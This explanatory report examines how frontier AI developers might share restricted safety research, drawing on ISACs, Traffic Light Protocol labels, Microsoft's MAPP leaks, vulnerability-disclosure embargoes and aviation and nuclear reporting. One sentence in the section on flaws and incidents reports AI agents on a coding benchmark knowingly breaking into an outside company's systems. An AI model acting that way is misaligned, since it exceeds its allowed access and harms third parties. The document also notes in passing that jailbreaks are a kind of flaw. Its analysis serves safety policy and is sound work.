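# Sharing restricted AI safety research: lessons from security information-sharing centers, vulnerability disclosure, aviation incident reporting and nuclear peer review

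## Restricted safety research and the four models for sharing it

AI safety research means checking whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and correcting them when they do not. Universities, nonprofits and AI companies publish much of it. Restricted research refers to findings that a company shares with chosen recipients, such as a rival's security team or a government testing institute, instead of publishing.

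Other industries have for decades shared sensitive information between organizations that are wary of one another. Banks and telephone companies exchange warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, people who find security flaws in software tell the maker before they tell the public. Pilots report their mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry set up, inspects American nuclear plants.

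Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) finds a training technique that makes a model follow a written list of rules even when users try hard to argue it out of them. Rival companies could use the technique to build safer models. However, an attacker could study it for gaps, and a state could use it with a different list of rules to keep chatbots from discussing a massacre. Researchers call such a technique dual-use because it can serve both protection and harm. The company can publish it, keep it secret, or share it with recipients it has vetted.

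Publication gets the technique to everyone who might need it, including small developers and academics whom no company would think to include on a sharing list. It also gives the technique to competitors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety techniques improve a model's performance as well as its behavior. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers meant it as a safety technique, but *on closed door ai safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits it with the rise of the chatbot and the profits that followed.

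Companies already keep some safety work to themselves. *On closed door AI safety research* recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The AI safety company Conjecture sorts its work in advance, with staff marking every project secret, private or public under its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. But most unpublished safety work probably goes unpublished because writing a paper takes time and many results are small. Whatever the reason, teams at different companies repeat each other's experiments, and a company that lacks an unpublished safety technique may go on to build a more powerful model without it.

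Sharing only with vetted recipients seems a sensible compromise, but the details a tester needs are often the ones an attacker wants. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants favored sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how much a company might share with outsiders who check its safeguards. At the cautious end, the company provides a general list of its safeguards. At the other end, it also provides filter thresholds, its safety training data and the weights of its classifiers, the smaller models that screen requests and answers. Anyone with all of this material can test the safeguards properly, including someone who stole it.

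Some researchers think published alignment research already helps censors. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment techniques, which make a model behave as someone intends, work equally well whoever that someone is. They note that China's internet regulator reportedly has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a chatbot must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Better refusal training helps a chatbot refuse those prompts just as it helps it refuse requests for bomb recipes. The argument against secrecy is that it limits outside scrutiny. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that when developers describe their safeguards, outside experts can find the weaknesses and developers can improve their practice. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation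 Model Impacts* (2026) warns that private disclosure cannot build the trust that public disclosure does. But publication does not guarantee scrutiny. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers in a small pilot and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Despite their concern about censorship, Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their alignment policies and methods, at least to independent auditors. It is also unclear whether restriction could keep a technique from a determined state.

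### Flaws, incidents and methods

"Safety information" can mean a flaw, an incident or a method. These may need different sharing arrangements, though people often talk as if one would work for all three.

A flaw is a weakness in a system. A familiar AI example is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make a model answer a request it should refuse. An incident is an event, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI agents trying to solve a coding benchmark broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the agents knew what they were doing. A safety method is a technique for making a model behave as intended, or for testing whether it does. One example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed and published. It uses a written set of principles to guide the criticism and revision of a model's answers, and the resulting preferences then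 steer the model's training. Changing the principles takes less technical work than collecting new human ratings, as Ball and Hackemann observe, and this would make the method easier for a censor to use too.

A developer can patch a flaw, which makes knowledge of it much less useful. After an incident, others mostly need an account of how it happened. A method stays useful to everyone who has it for as long as people keep building the kind of model it applies to. These categories overlap, since a good account of a break-in usually describes the flaw that let the intruder in.

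Rivals have shared a safety method even in circumstances far worse than commercial competition. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this happened because both sides clearly gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A training technique for a frontier model may be harder to share without revealing what else its owner knows.

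The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, draws a separate distinction based on the channel. The Forum is an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share some safety information with one another. The brief defines information sharing as a continuing exchange in all directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust and generally happens before any specific incident. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and is usually required by a law or an order. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it as it unfolds, which is mainly the job of the affected company's own staff.

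After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, response would mean stopping the agents and fixing the vulnerability. Reporting would mean notifying a regulator, if required, and sharing would mean telling other developers what to look for in their own agents. A method fits only sharing, because nobody has to file a report when a technique works.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will tell competitors less about near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) if doing so also obliges them to tell the regulator. It would send most near misses through voluntary channels and reserve mandatory reports for precisely defined events. The Forum represents the companies that would have to file those reports, so it has an interest in narrow mandates, but the effect it describes is plausible.

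### The four institutions

These institutions weren't designed for AI, but they can still offer lessons for it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and concluded that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ greatly, because it helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. A more serious limit is that nobody can observe what would have happened without these institutions, such as how many crashes American aviation would have had without its reporting system.

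ISACs began as a government idea. In a 1998 directive on protecting critical infrastructure, the Clinton administration told officials to encourage the creation of a center that would gather and analyze information from private companies and pass it on to industry and to an FBI-run threat center. NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, says the center was meant to be private and to sanitize the information before sharing it. The plan for one center led to several, each serving a different sector. Finance got its own, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and telecommunications followed in early 2000. More than 5,000 financial firms now belong to FS-ISAC. Much of the information they receive comes in alerts, which describe a threat or vulnerability, its severity and recommended solutions.

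Coordinated vulnerability disclosure has no fixed membership and involves whoever finds a flaw and whoever makes the product. Publishing at once would reveal the flaw to attackers before users have a fix, but telling only the maker would give the maker little reason to hurry. The finder therefore tells the maker privately first, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline. The practice covers only flaws, though some AI evaluators follow a similar order with broader findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of outside evaluators who work within AI companies, assumes that they show the developer their full findings before publishing, as the evaluation group METR did in pilot assessments. The developer could then have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the text.

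Aviation's incident reporting system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. On the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots but had no way of telling pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, pays for the system, and NASA, which has no part in enforcement, runs it. Anyone may report an incident, however minor, and the system has received more than 2.3 million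 reports. Of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, a little over half came from airline and air taxi pilots, and the rest from private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and others.

AI companies have roughly the same problem sharing safety information that airlines had in 1974. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that a failure or attack that one organization discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. The industry leaders, officials and other experts they consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among the AI security work they considered, after a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI.

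INPO also came out of an accident, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Kemeny Commission, which examined the accident, concluded that obeying government regulations was not enough to make a plant safe and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards, according to INPO's Pate in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*. The utilities founded INPO that same year. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it, though several startups with new reactor designs are hesitating to join, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO shares operating data, lessons from past events, and good practices that its staff see at one plant and recommend to the rest. Sharing good practices makes it the closest of the four models to a channel for methods.

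### Four questions for any sharing arrangement

These very different institutions can be compared by asking what their members share, why they contribute, what harm a leak would do, and what happens to a member who breaks the rules.

Members need to decide how much detail to share, as well as what kinds of information. A warning that a certain sort of jailbreak works on several models is much safer to circulate than the prompt itself, and for some purposes nearly as useful. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly said that the structure of a risk model may often help others more than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and apply less well in other settings.

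Sharing schemes are vulnerable to free-riding, in which a company benefits from others' reports but contributes none of its own. The Frontier Model Forum says that fears of regulatory penalties, legal liability and lost competitive advantage also make these schemes less valuable. INPO had an unusually strong argument for contributing, based on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. Camacho gives the example of Fukushima, the 2011 accident in Japan that halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to close its plants. Nobody knows yet whether a disaster at one AI company would hurt the others as badly, or whether they would simply gain its customers.

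The harm from a leak varies greatly. NASA already puts many of its aviation incident reports in a public database after analysts remove whatever could identify the pilot, so a leak would mainly expose names. A leaked software flaw helps attackers mostly until users install the fix, but a leaked research method can't be patched. The Manhattan Project suggests that such a method may not stay secret for long, since Soviet spies got through the project's security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, argues that an AI project protected as strictly as Los Alamos would still have rivals close behind. A sharing system also gathers many companies' secrets in one place, and Gekker and colleagues want its operators to guard the system itself as a high-value target.

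An association can in principle expel members who break its rules. Nobody can expel a researcher from vulnerability disclosure, and in aviation the more pressing concern is what happens to pilots who report their own mistakes. With AI, the breach to worry about may be commercial use rather than a leak. A developer that receives a rival's safety method after promising to use it only for safety could use it to build a better-selling product, much as human feedback helped to sell chatbots, and the rival would have little chance of noticing.

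## Trust tiers: how security centers decide who may see what

ISACs control sensitive information by vetting the organizations that join and labeling each message to limit how far a recipient may pass it on.

### How a report moves through FS-ISAC

The Clinton White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) left private companies to decide what the center did and how it related to the government, preferably on a voluntary basis. The directive proposed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model because that agency had extensive exchanges with people outside the federal government. It also proposed that the center have no regulatory or law enforcement role, so the center itself could not penalize a bank for what the bank reported.

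FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, still bars regulators from its members' channels, except for specially authorized staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own agency's systems. Under its *Operating Rules*, only regulated financial firms and financial trade associations can be full members. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators, and the forum's *CERES Operating Rules* allow anonymous submissions.

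FS-ISAC vets each applicant and has it sign a membership agreement before its staff get accounts. Much of this vetting is probably easy, since banking supervisors have already examined most of the firms that apply. Companies that sell security products can take part but cannot use the members' chat platform or SHARE, the application that holds the alerts. Small American banks and credit unions can choose to receive only critical warnings. Full members fall into numbered tiers, which seem to have more to do with dues than with trust and determine such things as how many accounts a firm gets and whether it pays extra for an automated feed.

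Suppose a bank's employees receive emails that imitate the company that runs its payroll, and one employee types a password into a fake login page. The bank's security team reports this to SHARE. Software checks that the report came from a real member and pulls out the threat indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that others can search for, such as the address of the fake page. The software compares these with earlier reports and commercial databases, and an FS-ISAC analyst assesses the report and prepares an alert. The alert goes to groups of members set by tier, region or shared interest. Members with the automated feed also receive the indicators in a form their own security systems can read.

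FS-ISAC knows which bank sent a report, but it leaves the bank's name off the alert unless the bank explicitly agrees to include it. It also needs the bank's permission before giving the information to a government agency, and it does not tell the agency which bank sent it.

Anonymity can discourage sharing, though. Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's ISAC, described FS-ISAC's early days at a conference panel (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). She said banks were reluctant to put their names on what they shared, which discouraged other banks from sharing. Members contributed more when they could see who was contributing. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a sharing group needs some members willing to go first under their own names.

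### Five labels for one message

The bank's alert also carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of markings that show how far a recipient may pass information on. FIRST, an international forum of security teams, maintains the standard and released the current version, TLP 2.0, in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER. People often count it as a fifth label, as does RH-ISAC's *Member Code of Conduct*, written for retailers and hotels. The bank could send its message about the fake payroll emails under any of these labels.

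| Label | Who may learn of the bank's message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals the bank told. Someone who heard it at a meeting cannot repeat it to a colleague who missed the meeting. |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know. |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need the message to protect themselves. |
| GREEN | Other banks and the wider security community, but not through any public channel. |
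| CLEAR | Anyone. A recipient could post it on a website. |

The sender picks the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. A sensible bank might split its message, marking the address of the fake page GREEN so that others can block it, and marking the amount it lost RED.

AMBER causes the most trouble. A security company that receives an AMBER message may warn the banks it protects, but it should mark their copies AMBER+STRICT. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains that if those banks could pass the message to their own clients, and the clients to theirs, AMBER would soon amount to the same thing as GREEN. Inside an ISAC, the staff may send members an AMBER message the center has received, but one member may not forward it to another. If the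 message is marked AMBER+STRICT, even the staff need the sender's permission to share it with members. A company can still act on a message it cannot forward, for example by blocking the fake page on a client's network without telling the client why.

FS-ISAC uses its own version of the labels. Its published rules have no AMBER+STRICT and still use WHITE, the old name for CLEAR. Members may show AMBER information to an outside service provider that is contractually bound to keep it confidential, whereas CISA's guide would require them to ask the sender first. Unlike the international standard, FS-ISAC's rules do not allow AMBER information to go to clients. FS-ISAC treats anything unlabeled as AMBER, but CISA tells people at a meeting to assume an unlabeled remark is CLEAR. A company that belongs to several groups could easily break a rule without knowing it.

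TLP has no legal force. CISA has described this as one of its strengths, because very different kinds of organizations can use it. The US government follows the labels on information shared voluntarily, but the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) makes an exception where a label conflicts with law or policy. One such law is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which requires federal agencies to share certain threat indicators with one another.

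An ISAC can give TLP some legal force by contract. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* includes TLP in its terms, and the restrictions on RED and AMBER information still apply to firms that have left. Disputes go to binding arbitration in New York, Paris or Singapore. The parties normally have to keep the result secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often disputes reach arbitration. In ordinary cases, the main penalty is probably that other members stop sharing information with the offender, or that the offender loses its membership.

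That penalty matters because membership is worth having. Anderson told the same panel about a small Midwestern bank that Iran-linked hackers knocked offline in 2012, apparently because it shared a name with a much larger institution. Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart.

TLP also restricts only who may see a message, so a recipient can obey the label and still use what it learned to compete with the sender. Some ISACs have separate rules on use. FS-ISAC's confidentiality rules largely limit the use of members' secrets to reducing risk. *Operating Rules v6.0* (2026), from the Australian center CI-ISAC, forbids members from using what they learn there to take competitive advantage of one another. Frontier developers would need a similar rule for safety methods, though it would be hard to enforce.

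### The arithmetic of leaks

Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Suppose each reader of a secret independently has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, on purpose, through carelessness or because someone hacks their account. The chance that all n readers keep the secret for the year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, 30 readers have about a 3% chance of at least one leak that year, and 300 readers have about a 26% chance. With 5,000 readers, or roughly one for each member of FS-ISAC, the chance is more than 99%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true rate is hard to know because many leaks go unnoticed.

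When the risks are small, the chance of a leak is roughly the number of readers multiplied by each reader's chance of leaking. Vetting that made each reader ten times less likely to leak would therefore let a group of 300 keep secrets about as well as a group of 30 did before. But this formula assumes that all readers are equally reliable, and they rarely are. Admitting one unreliable reader can undo most of the benefit of a short list. If 29 readers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 20% chance, the group's risk is about 22%, almost as high as that of 300 readers with a 0.1% chance each.

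The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that one reader's leak doesn't change the chance of another's. But readers share employers, email systems and governments. If 30 readers kept the secret on one server and it could leak only through a break-in there, their combined risk would be 0.1% instead of 3%. More often, shared weaknesses make the risk higher than calculated, because people tend to leave them out when they estimate p. For example, a law that requires every reader in one country to tell the government could raise all their risks at once.

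The risk of a leak depends as much on how long information must stay secret as on how many people can read it. With 300 readers, the risk is about 2.5% over one month and about 78% over five years. Even with 30 readers, it reaches 14% over five years. ISACs can keep long distribution lists because they mostly handle information that is soon out of date, such as the address of a fake login page. A safety method that stays useful for years needs a much shorter list.

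### Microsoft's early-warning program

Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to tell security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it releases the patches, so that these companies can have protection ready for their customers. According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), about 100 companies take part. Most get 24 hours' notice, and a smaller vetted group can get up to two weeks. Microsoft has also given partners proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how a flaw works and can give an attacker a head start. Partners promise to keep the material confidential and not to take part in attacks.

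In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the part of Windows that lets people operate a computer remotely. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. The code appeared to match what MAPP partners had received, as Wee, a Microsoft director, wrote in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012). The code also contained a packet of data that Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who found the flaw, had written for the original report, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That May, Microsoft removed the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech from the program for breaking its confidentiality agreement, as Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012).

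Auriemma's packet was an accidental fingerprint. A sender can add one deliberately by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, which makes a leaked file easier to trace. This would work less well for a training method, because a recipient could explain it without passing on the file.

Microsoft said in 2012 that it had tightened its controls, but in 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign, as Claims Journal (2025) recounts. In July 2025, hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's software for managing documents. A researcher had demonstrated the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and Microsoft planned to release a fix on July 8. It notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7, according to Satter, in *Microsoft scales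 back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. The attackers breached more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers for at least some of the attacks, but Beijing denied involvement.

The timing suggests a leak from MAPP. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys reports of software flaws, called a leak by someone in MAPP "the likeliest scenario". Several hacking groups also struck at about the same time, which would be odd if each had found the flaw independently. But nobody has publicly proved that a partner leaked it. Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories", and the details could have got out another way. ProPublica found that a team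 of Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, though this does not show that the team leaked anything.

Microsoft changed the program without naming a culprit. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government no longer get proof-of-concept code. They now get a general written description when the patch comes out, instead of a day or more earlier. The change probably makes leaks less damaging, but it also gives Chinese security companies less time to protect their customers, many of whom use Microsoft software. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that keeping Chinese partners in the program was still useful because it showed the United States more of what China can do.

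### Members who have to tell their government

The country test refers mainly to a 2021 Chinese regulation. Press accounts usually say it requires any company or researcher who finds a software flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, but lawyers describe a narrower duty. Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products* places it on suppliers of network products, and Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, ties it to flaws in products the supplier itself provides. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) treats the 48-hour deadline as current law.

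On the narrower reading, a Chinese security company that learned of a Microsoft flaw through MAPP might not have to report it under this regulation. But many of these companies have other ties to the state. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP and found that 12 were official "technical support units" for a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten were in the top grade, whose members submit at least 20 flaws a year, at least three of them critical. All of this was on public lists, so Microsoft could have considered it when vetting the companies.

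Besides using such reports for defense, the ministry exploits flaws that people submit to the Chinese government, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report for the US Congress. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* describes an Atlantic Council study that similarly found that state-sponsored hackers receive information about the flaws companies report.

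A confidentiality agreement cannot do much about this, because a company may sign in good faith and later receive an order that it cannot lawfully refuse. Threatening to expel the company will not help either if its government would punish it more severely for disobeying. Vetting usually covers whether a member is honest and careful, and it should also cover what the member's government can make it do. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* adds that the regulation prohibits disclosing flaws to foreign entities, so a Chinese member might be able to receive information but not contribute much.

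Other governments can compel disclosure too. Under its rules, FS-ISAC asks members to warn it before they hand over confidential information in response to a subpoena, if the law permits. A subpoena is narrower than a standing duty to report flaws, and the recipient can often challenge it in court. A Chinese or European developer might still worry about what an American member would have to tell the US government.

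### Three tiers for government safety institutes

Governments face a similar problem with their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Institutes from several countries have formed an international network. The British and American institutes know the most because the leading companies are nearby and have given them access to models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for these two institutes to decide what to share with the others.

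Thurnherr asks two questions about information that would be useful to share. Could it include a company's proprietary secrets? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

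The first tier, "No Brainers", includes standards for testing models, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as Inspect, which the British institute built. The "Gray Area" includes early safety research, forecasts of AI capabilities, and detailed testing methods. The last tier, "High Trust", includes model weights, companies' algorithmic secrets, and detailed reports of break-ins at frontier developers. Results of tests done before a model's release fall in the Gray Area if the institutes share them after the release, and under High Trust if they share them before it.

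Thurnherr's scheme sorts whole categories of information before anyone sends anything, whereas under TLP the sender labels each message to show how far the recipient may share it. Sorting by category would save officials from arguing over every document, but the categories are broad. Thurnherr accepts that they need dividing further and that the sorting will change as the network does.

Safety methods are the hardest to sort because Thurnherr finds no clear line between safety and capabilities research, and detailed testing instructions could also help someone misuse a model. Much of the research this sharing is meant to spread therefore falls into the "Gray Area", where the scheme gives officials little guidance.

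Sharing too much is also a risk for the institutes themselves, because companies may stop telling them things that the law does not require. An institute that holds a developer's secrets therefore has much the same reason for caution as an ISAC. Thurnherr's proposal is tentative and does not report any trial of the tiers.

### Tiers for frontier developers

Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes some parts of a tier system easier. If five companies had six readers each, the list would have 30 people, short enough to keep the risk of a leak fairly low for a while. The readers could also know one another personally. An organization like FS-ISAC cannot offer that to most of its members, who are spread across 75 countries according to ITSPmagazine's *Global Collaboration for Financial Security*.

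But removing names protects senders less well in a small group. When FS-ISAC removes a bank's name from an alert, thousands of banks could have sent it. An unsigned report about an odd failure in a very large training run could have come from perhaps five companies, and engineers at the other four could probably guess which one. The planned AI-ISAC could hide senders better by admitting the many companies that merely use AI, but its reports would then have many more readers.

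Expulsion is also awkward in a small group. FS-ISAC would lose little by expelling one bank, but a group of five developers would lose a fifth of its members and whatever the expelled company knew. The remaining members would also have less influence over a company that was still training powerful models. A member might therefore reasonably doubt that the others would ever expel it for leaking or free-riding.

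Staff turnover raises the chance of a leak. FS-ISAC requires member firms to report immediately when anyone with an account leaves, so that it can cut off their access. This works well for a database of threat indicators, but a researcher who has learned a training method still knows it after changing jobs, and AI researchers often move between rival companies. Suppose a list always has 30 readers, and a quarter of them leave and are replaced every year. After four years, about 60 people know the secret, and half of them no longer work where they learned it. At the same 0.1% risk per person, the chance of a leak in a year has risen from 3% to about 6%, and people who have joined a competitor may well be riskier.

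Tying access to named people as well as to companies would help a little. The *Membership Guide* of REN-ISAC, which serves universities and research networks, divides the membership into compartments and has a section on whether the member is the institution or the individual. A group of developers could clear particular researchers for a particular method and keep a record of everyone who had seen it. The record would help with an investigation but would not stop anyone from using what they remembered.

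The hardest question is whether to include developers under different governments. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all build large AI models, and The Wire China found all three on Microsoft's list of MAPP partners. Tencent was also in the top grade of contributors to the Ministry of State Security's database, while Alibaba and Baidu were not listed as contributors. The 2021 regulation covers security flaws in network products. It is unclear whether a jailbreak would count, but a safety method would not. Still, a group that admitted these companies would have to assume that the Chinese government could learn what they learned. That would be fine for some information, and even desirable, since everyone benefits if Chinese models are also hard to misuse.

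Microsoft's current arrangement might work for jailbreaks. Developers in the inner tier could get the actual prompt immediately, and those in the outer tier could get a general description after the affected companies had fixed their models. But with a safety method there is no fix to wait for, and a general description might either be enough for a rival to rebuild the method or be too vague to be useful.

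## Embargoes: how software flaws are kept secret until they are fixed

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, those who know about a software flaw keep it secret from the first private report until the maker releases a fix or a deadline passes. This secrecy is called an embargo. Microsoft's early warnings to security companies come near the end of the process.

### One flaw, from report to publication

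Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made picture can take over any phone or computer that opens it. The flaw is in free image-decoding software that phone makers, browser companies and Linux distributors, which package the Linux operating system for users, have all built into their products.

The researcher writes privately to the decoder's developers. A good report names the affected version, describes the problem and the conditions that trigger it, and includes a reproducer, which is code or a file that makes the fault happen. *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, requires all four for flaws in the kernel, the core of Linux. If the developers don't answer, or if too many companies use the decoder for one person to contact, the researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview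 of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report before they contact the developers, and they may decline a valid case because it is minor or they are short of time.

The developers then triage the report by reproducing the fault and deciding how urgent it is. Most reports sent to the Linux kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary bugs. A software maker might also dismiss a real flaw to avoid the work of fixing it. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, discourages this by publishing the technical details of any flaw a maker declines to fix (Google Project Zero, 2019).

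The developers then write and test a fix, often with the researcher's help. Secrecy makes this harder. Linux kernel documentation warns that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix, because it can test less and may overlook legitimate uses that the fix would break.

A fix to the decoder protects nobody until phone makers, browser companies and Linux distributors add it to their own products, so some of them get advance notice. The distributors get theirs through a private mailing list, and Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out its rules. Members may use what they read there to fix the flaw for their users and for almost nothing else. They can't tell customers or colleagues in other parts of the company, which makes the rule stricter than TLP:AMBER. Anyone who causes a leak must report it immediately and investigate. To join, a distributor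 needs someone to vouch for it and at least a year's record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public.

People disagree about how widely to share a flaw before it is fixed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets the organization give advance notice to anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including companies whose products turn out to be unaffected, and to operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Google Project Zero normally refuses to tell third parties and asks makers not to tell them unnecessarily. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

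On the agreed day, the companies release their updates and the researcher publishes an account of the flaw. If the researcher used the distributors' list, the account must include enough detail for people outside the list to fix the flaw too. The researcher can hold back working attack code for longer, though Openwall encourages publishing it within 30 days. The flaw also usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

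### Why the deadlines differ

| Who sets the limit | When the clock starts | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First report | 45 days, with or without a fix |
| Google Project Zero | Report to the maker | 90 days. If a fix arrives in time, the details follow 30 days after the fix. |
| Openwall, for the Linux distributors' list | First message to the list | 14 days, preferably under 7 |
| Linux kernel documentation, for the kernel's security team | Start of the release process, once a fix exists | 7 days, exceptionally 14 |

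CERT/CC considers 45 days already a tough deadline for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes even when no fix exists because researchers who see no progress often publish on their own to pressure the maker to act. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and allows more time if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

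Google Project Zero's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting software makers choose when a flaw would be disclosed. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Slow fixes do more harm when attackers also know about the flaws, and the researchers saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying the same ones. Project Zero now gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus up to 14 more if they commit to releasing a fix within those extra days. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

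The deadline seems to work. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. That left 60, or about 3%, for the team to publish without a fix. There is no comparison group, though the earlier decade gives some idea of what happened without deadlines. Software companies may also have become faster for other reasons.

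The 30 days after a fix give users time to install it. Waiting much longer to publish the flaw would mainly hurt defenders, because attackers can work out what it was by comparing the software before and after the fix.

In July 2025 Project Zero added a step to deal with what Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap". In the picture example, this is the time between the decoder's developers finishing their fix and a phone maker adding it to a phone. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces which product it affects, who received the report and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. A phone maker that sees the announcement can ask the developers about the fix instead of waiting to hear.

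Google Project Zero was still using the 90-day deadline in November 2026. *Reporting Transparency*, its public list for this trial, lists fix times ranging from less than a day for a small font library to 101 days for a graphics chip. Six flaws on the list had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

Linux distributors get much less time because they mostly have to package and test a fix that someone else has written. But that period starts with the first message to their mailing list, even if no fix exists yet, so a researcher who writes too early could force publication before the kernel developers have finished. The kernel's security team therefore asks researchers not to contact the list until the developers have accepted a fix.

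### Spectre and Meltdown

Google Project Zero has made exceptions to its deadlines for only 10 of 2,103 flaws. The longest exception, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most of the world's computers.

A modern processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces stay in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can recover secrets from these traces by timing how quickly the processor fetches different data. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre made other programs expose their own memory, and it worked on chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. The repairs required work from chip makers, operating system developers, browser companies and cloud providers, and some of them slowed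 computers down.

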